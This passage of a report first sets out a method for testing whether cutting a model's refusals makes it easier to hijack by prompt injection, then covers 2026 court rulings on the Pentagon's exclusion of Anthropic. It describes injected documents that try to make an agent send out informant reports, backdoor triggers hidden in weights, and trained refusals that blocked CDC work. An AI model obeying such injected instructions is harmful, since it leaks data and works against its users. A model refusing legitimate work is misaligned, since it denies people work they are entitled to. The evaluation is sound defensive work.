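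1. Prepare both versions from the same starting weights. If the vendor retrained the model to reduce refusals, it should also retrain a control version on similar material that leaves them alone, and repeat the training with several random seeds. Without a control, nobody can tell whether the reduced refusals or the retraining itself caused a difference.
2. Check that both versions receive identical prompts, token by token. Fafuła discarded a complete run because an outdated template had garbled one model's instructions.
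3. Give both versions the same set of documents with hidden instructions, then let attackers adapt their attacks to each version. Some instructions should request something harmful, such as sending out informant reports, and others something trivial, such as recording a wrong date. If only the harmful ones succeed more often after the change, the model had probably been resisting them by refusing the subject.
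4. Give both versions legitimate questions, including some with alarming vocabulary and some with documents planted to provoke a refusal. As the title of *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) suggests, a model that refused every request would get a perfect score on the attacks alone.
5. Count outcomes from the system's records where possible. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents, a language model judged 19.6% of attacks successful, while a fixed set of checks gave 15.4%.
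6. Look for changes that nobody predicted. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes software that compares two versions' answers and lists the differences, such as more wrong dates or weaker self-correction.

The evaluator needs to count successful injections, leaks, forbidden actions and mistaken refusals. An injection succeeds if the agent tries to follow the hidden instruction, even if other software then blocks the attempt. A leak occurs when restricted text reaches someone who is not allowed to see it. A forbidden action is one that takes effect without the user's authorisation. A mistaken refusal is a refusal to do legitimate work. The figures below are invented and show the number of cases in 1,000 trials.

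| Refusals | External restrictions | Successful injections | Leaks | Forbidden actions | Mistaken refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | Light | 20 | 8 | 12 | 120 |
| Reduced | Light | 50 | 21 | 30 | 30 |
| Current | Strict | 20 | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| Reduced | Strict | 50 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

In this example, reducing refusals made the model easier to hijack, but the strict restrictions prevented the leaks and forbidden actions. The department might accept the new version for an agent that always runs under strict restrictions and reject it for one that doesn't. It would also need to check whether any of the 50 injections had distorted a summary, which the restrictions can't prevent. If leaks had occurred under strict restrictions, engineers would need to find the hole in the external software, whichever version of the model had exposed it.

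The evaluator also has to rule out chance. Injections succeeded in 2% of trials with the current refusals and 5% with the reduced ones, so the calculation is:

- difference: 5 − 2 = 3 percentage points
- standard error: √(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 1,000 + 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.0082, or 0.82 points
- 95% interval: 3 ± 1.96 × 0.82, or about 1.4 to 4.6 points

The whole interval is above zero, so the increase is probably real. With only 100 trials of each version, the same rates would give an interval from about −2.1 to 8.1 points. Because that interval includes zero, an official might report that the test found no significant difference, even though the result would also be consistent with an increase of eight points.

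The department should therefore decide in advance how large an increase in the attack success rate it would accept, and approve the change only if the top of the confidence interval is below that limit. If the limit is one percentage point, it would take about 1,500 trials of each version to show that the increase is below it, even if exactly 2% of attacks succeeded against each.

Using the same attacks on both versions makes the test more precise. Suppose 15 of the 1,000 attacks worked on both versions, 5 only on the current one and 35 only on the new one. The totals are still 20 and 50, but the interval narrows to about 1.8 to 4.2 points, because attacks that have the same result on both versions add little uncertainty to the difference.

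These calculations treat every trial as independent, but a thousand rewordings of 20 basic attacks provide much less information than a thousand different attacks. Fafuła dealt with a similar problem by treating the experiment's 18 weeks, rather than its 21,600 decisions, as the independent units.

### Which security properties depend on the model

| Group | Security properties |
|---|---|
| Hold whatever the model does, if the external software works | Encryption of stored weights, the network boundary, the filter on documents, the agent's permitted tools and recipients, and the limit on outgoing data |
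| Depend on the model's behaviour | Resistance to hidden instructions, complete and accurate summaries, withholding a secret already in the prompt, honest statements of confidence, and answering legitimate questions |
| Not yet measured in the studies above | How reducing refusals changes prompt injection and leakage in the same model, and how it affects the closed models that vendors tailor for governments |

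The Hydra principle applies to the properties that hold whatever the model does, although the evaluator should still test them for faults.

For the properties that depend on behaviour, existing experiments show that side effects occur, but not how large they will be in a particular model. Moderate changes to refusals had modest effects on most tasks, and one of the eight models that Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned on bad data barely changed.

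Vendors and the department are better placed to fill the remaining gap than outsiders, who can't obtain the government versions of closed models. The department replaced most of its classified models during 2026, but comparing the old and new models couldn't have settled the question, because they differed in far more than their refusals. To settle it, a vendor would have to supply two versions of the same model that differ, as far as possible, only in what they refuse.

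## When a vendor's behaviour limits are judged a security risk

In 2026, two American courts disagreed on the legal question of whether a vendor's limits on its model's behaviour are a security risk. Both cases followed the Department of Defense's exclusion of Anthropic, which had kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Engineers can test the separate question of whether a model that refuses less is also less secure.

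### From ultimatum to lawsuit

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept a contract term allowing "all lawful uses". He said that if it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and make it supply Claude without its usage restrictions. It seems inconsistent to call the same company both a supply-chain risk and essential to national security.

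Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation on social media, adding that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and two days later the department's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

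Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged his use of each in a separate court on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court on 26 March. Challenges under the other statute must go to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, which on 8 April let the exclusion stand while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges contrasted a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with courts managing how the department gets its AI during an active conflict.

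### The two statutes

The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) concerned 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing. The decision sets out the definition of supply-chain risk, which has four elements: a person, an act, a stage in the product's life, and an effect. If a foreign agent in a factory adds code to a router so that it copies traffic, the agent is the person, adding the code is the act, manufacturing is the stage, and surveillance is the effect.

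Judge Lin's case concerned 10 U.S.C. § 3252, an older law that applies only to the Defense Department's national security systems. Its definition is similar but narrower.

| | § 4713 | § 3252 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may act | "Any person" | "An adversary" |
| What they may do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function "or otherwise subvert" |
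| At what stage | From a product's design to its retirement | From a system's design to its maintenance |
| With what effect | Surveil, deny, disrupt "or otherwise manipulate" the product's use or its data | Surveil, deny, disrupt "or otherwise degrade" the system's use |
| Notice to the supplier | Before the decision, unless an urgent national security interest justifies a delay | The statute does not require it beforehand, but the Constitution may |
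| Which court reviews it | Only the D.C. Circuit | An ordinary federal district court |

Under both statutes, the secretary must decide in writing that an exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Neither statute allows the department to forbid its contractors from doing any business with a supplier. The government conceded in California that the ban on such business in Hegseth's announcement had no statutory basis.

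### The Michael memorandum and the record

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government's justification came almost entirely from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, dated 2 March. Michael was also the department's negotiator with Anthropic. The department's rules under § 3252 call for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael was the under secretary for research and engineering. He said his office had taken over such assessments for AI.

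Michael's most general concern was opacity. He wrote that the department would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party", which might have hidden biases or backdoors. The concern is technically sound, because testers are unlikely to find a well-chosen backdoor trigger in a model's weights. But it also applies to the models that replaced Claude, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box model.

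He also warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might "drift" as the company introduced new data. The undisputed evidence contradicted this, because deployed models are static and Anthropic can't access them. It can only supply a new model, which the cloud provider and the department test before approving. The department decides when to install it.

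The government changed its argument as this became clear. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, government lawyers were writing that the department's "true concern" was not real-time access but a poisoned future version. A vendor could deliver such a version, but so could many of the department's other software suppliers.

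Michael argued that Anthropic's contract terms would give the company an "operational veto", and that terms restricting the department more than the law did were enough to meet the definition in § 3252. But the disputed bans existed only in the usage policy, so the model would have kept running if an officer had ignored them.

The department's remaining argument was that it had lost trust in Anthropic. Michael wrote that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press while private talks continued, and had questioned the use of its technology during active operations. He later said that an unnamed Anthropic executive had raised the question with a software supplier. The record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about law, ethics or Claude's ability to do the job. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to the use of its technology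 in those operations.

Michael's own conduct also suggested that the loss of trust was less than complete. On 4 March, the day after the formal determination, he emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Officials may keep negotiating with a company they distrust, but they would be less likely to if they believed it was about to sabotage their weapons systems.

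### The refusals at the CDC

The government's best evidence that Anthropic's limits could obstruct official work was a 2025 incident in which the commercial Claude refused some of the CDC's prompts. Government lawyers cited it repeatedly. Judge Lin found nothing to suggest that the CDC was dissatisfied with Anthropic's fix or thought the refusals malicious. The incident shows that refusals trained into a model can interrupt government work, but it is weak evidence about how often Claude Gov, which is trained differently, would refuse a military request. Anthropic said its government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance, apart from the dispute over usage terms.

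### Judge Lin's ruling

On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She held that § 3252 covers covert acts and hacks, not an openly stated position on contract terms. A supplier doesn't become a potential adversary by asking questions or stubbornly insisting on a term. The department had other ways to deal with a supplier it no longer wanted, including choosing another one.

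The government replied that ordinary purchasing rules would not fully solve the problem, because Claude was also inside other contractors' products. This is reasonable, since a department that stopped buying directly from Anthropic could still receive Claude through Palantir. Judge Lin answered that Michael had not raised this concern in his memorandum, and that existing rules restrict contractors' use of excluded subcontractors.

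Judge Lin also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. He said that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but neither the record nor his letters to Congress contained any discussion of such measures. Michael's memorandum was dated one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. She concluded that the official reasons appeared to be a pretext.

On the constitutional question, the judge ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment protects. She pointed out that the department had accepted the same usage restrictions for two years. During that time, it gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The record contained no mention of a supply-chain risk until the disagreement became public, and Michael listed the company's statements to the press among the reasons for the designation.

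### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and the dissent

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under § 4713 by 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude was a risk. He relied on three facts: Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude to prevent tasks it disapproves of, those restrictions had blocked government users' requests more than once, and a dispute had arisen over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an operation already under way. The department was therefore uncertain whether Claude would work as needed.

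The D.C. Circuit read the executive's comment much less favourably than Judge Lin did. She described a question that Amodei had already answered, while the court described a dispute that left a military user unsure of its software. The court was also willing to defer more to the department on national security.

The majority read § 4713 as not requiring a bad motive. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, quotes the majority's definitions. To "manipulate" means "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and to "deny" means "to decline to grant or allow". Under this reading, a supplier's risk depends on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

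Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this point. She concluded that Congress wrote the law against "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", and that Anthropic had done no such thing. She warned that the majority's reading treats a contractor as a certain manipulator, not just a possible one, once it is willing and able to enforce restrictions the department considers unreasonable. At the hearing in May, she had said of Michael's claims about bad motives, "I do not see any evidence of maliciousness", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

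Henderson did not decide whether the exclusion was retaliation, because she found that the statute didn't authorise it, but the majority decided that it wasn't retaliation. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes Katsas's argument from the timeline. Anthropic had advocated limits on AI since its founding, but the department still gave it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The department also kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January 2026, and acted only after Anthropic refused the contract term.

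The timeline is good evidence that the refusal mattered, and the refusal probably explains why the department stopped using Claude. It explains less well why Michael cited press statements in a risk assessment, or why Hegseth tried to stop every contractor from dealing with the company. The courts may have disagreed partly because they were reviewing actions of different scope. Judge Lin was considering Hegseth's broad announcement, the president's order and a formal designation, whereas the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion under § 4713.

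The courts also disagreed about when the government had to give Anthropic notice and a chance to respond. Judge Lin held that it should have done so before acting, since static models posed no emergency. The D.C. Circuit held that prompt notice and a fair chance to respond afterwards were enough. Anthropic pointed out to the D.C. Circuit that the department wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months while banning other contractors from using it. That makes the claim of urgency harder to accept, although a long phase-out may have been the only practical way to replace software in daily use.

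### Does a disclosed refusal "manipulate" a product?

The wording of § 4713 gives the majority some support. In 2018 Congress wrote "any person" where the older law had "an adversary", and it put "maliciously" before only one of the listed acts. Even a loyal American company could make a product that fails when soldiers need it.

But judges usually read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it. In § 4713, "otherwise manipulate" follows sabotage, malicious functions and data extraction. A refusal the vendor announced in advance doesn't resemble these, because the customer knows about it and can decide not to buy.

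Under the majority's definitions, little falls outside the statute. Every developer "skillfully arranges" the design of its own product, so ordinary engineering meets that part of the test. Nearly every licence also withholds something. For example, a company that sells a mapping program for 100 users denies it to the 101st. The only remaining limits are that the exclusion must be necessary and that no milder measure is available, and courts defer heavily to the department on both.

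The reasoning has another weakness, even if the definitions were right. The restrictions Katsas described are in Claude's training, while the two disputed bans were in the contract. Hegseth was prepared to keep using Claude if Anthropic signed. Signing would have removed the contractual bans without changing the model's weights, so the installed model would have refused the same requests as before. If trained refusals were the danger, the department was willing to accept that danger once Anthropic signed.

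The best argument for treating a vendor's contract limits as a security risk is that the same company sets the limits and trains the model. According to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic trains Claude to respect values such as privacy and political freedom. That training might lead the model to refuse lawful intelligence work that nobody had thought to test. A company that considers certain uses wrong may also train its next model more strictly, and if it had promised to allow all lawful uses, the department would have grounds to object. This is a sensible reason to prefer another supplier, but a weaker reason to put the company in the same legal category as a saboteur.

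### Which other vendors the ruling could reach

The table applies the two readings of § 4713 to different kinds of vendor limit. It covers only whether a limit meets the definition. To exclude a vendor, the department would also have to find the exclusion necessary.

| Vendor's limit | Majority's reading | Henderson's reading |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden trigger that disables the model in a crisis | Covered | Covered |
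| A trained refusal that the vendor has disclosed | Covered | Not covered |
| A classifier that the vendor runs openly and that can block requests | Covered | Not covered |
| A contractual ban that the vendor is able and willing to enforce | Covered, in Henderson's view of the majority's logic | Not covered |

The majority's reading of the definition would cover practically every commercial language model, because all the major ones refuse some requests. OpenAI's classifiers can block a request on a classified network, so they "deny" a use more directly than Claude Gov's monitor, which could not block requests. OpenAI has signed a contract for all lawful purposes, and the department does not want to exclude it. But OpenAI is protected because the department is satisfied with that contract, and a later secretary could take a different view.

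In practice, the ruling doesn't go quite that far. The majority had evidence of past refusals, an argument during an operation and a term that the department considered essential. A court might reject the exclusion of a vendor whose model had only declined to help make nerve gas, but it would probably do so because the exclusion was unnecessary, since the definition would offer the vendor little help.

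Trade associations had warned of this danger before either ruling. In a brief that Judge Lin quoted, they reported "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray", and said their members feared similar treatment without findings or process. One of Anthropic's partners replaced Claude on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than 100 business customers asked Anthropic about the consequences of working with it. Much of that alarm probably came from Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic, a ban the government no longer defends.

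CCIA argues that the D.C. Circuit turned a defence against foreign espionage into a way to pressure American suppliers. CCIA's members sell to the government and benefit when it has less power over contract terms, but their concern is understandable. A supplier that refuses a term normally risks losing the sale. After this ruling, it also risks an official finding that its product endangers national security, which other customers will notice.

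That finding could discourage vendors from disclosing their models' restrictions. Under a test that ignores motive, a company gains no legal benefit from announcing what its model refuses to do, and the announcement provides evidence against it. A department that wants an accurate list of trained restrictions before it tests a model has reason to be concerned.

### What testing before deployment can settle

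At the May hearing, Katsas said "the model is still unpredictable", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The department already had a way to reduce that uncertainty. Before approving each Claude model, evaluators gave it prompts that imitated real work and compared its answers with those of earlier models and people. Anthropic did not run or supervise the tests. Judge Lin noted that the government never explained why these tests were inadequate.

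Tests can give a useful estimate of how often a model refuses ordinary work. If evaluators try 3,000 independent, realistic requests and the model refuses none, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below:

3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.001, or 0.1%

An office that makes 20,000 requests a day could still get up to 20 refusals. Refusals can cluster on high-consequence subjects, so evaluators need to test those subjects separately. For ordinary refusals, this testing is probably enough to decide whether a model is fit for a given job, especially if a second vendor's model is available as a backup.

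Clean test results can't rule out deliberate sabotage in any supplier's model. To single out Anthropic, the department needed some reason to think it was more likely than other suppliers to plant a trigger, and its evidence for that was essentially the dispute itself.

Tests also can't settle whether a contract permits a particular operation, because that depends on the wording and on the people who interpret it. A clause requiring both sides to keep the model running during an operation and argue about the terms afterwards would have been a narrower remedy. Anthropic would have given up little by agreeing to it, since it couldn't switch off a deployed model. But the clause would not have resolved Hegseth's objection to a vendor setting limits at all.

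### The appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the petition's claim that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with earlier rulings.

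Outside lawyers have given the petition some support. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. Morse predicts a rehearing, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and agreeing to a rehearing would not commit the court to reversing the ruling. The petition was still pending in mid-November.

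In the California case, the government appealed Judge Lin's March injunction. Both sides then asked the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision. Judge Lin's August ruling doesn't restore Anthropic's place on classified networks, because she had no power to review the exclusion under § 4713.

If the full D.C. Circuit adopts Henderson's reading, the department can still buy from other companies, and it has already moved nearly all its classified work to them. The decision would matter more to those companies because their models also refuse some requests.
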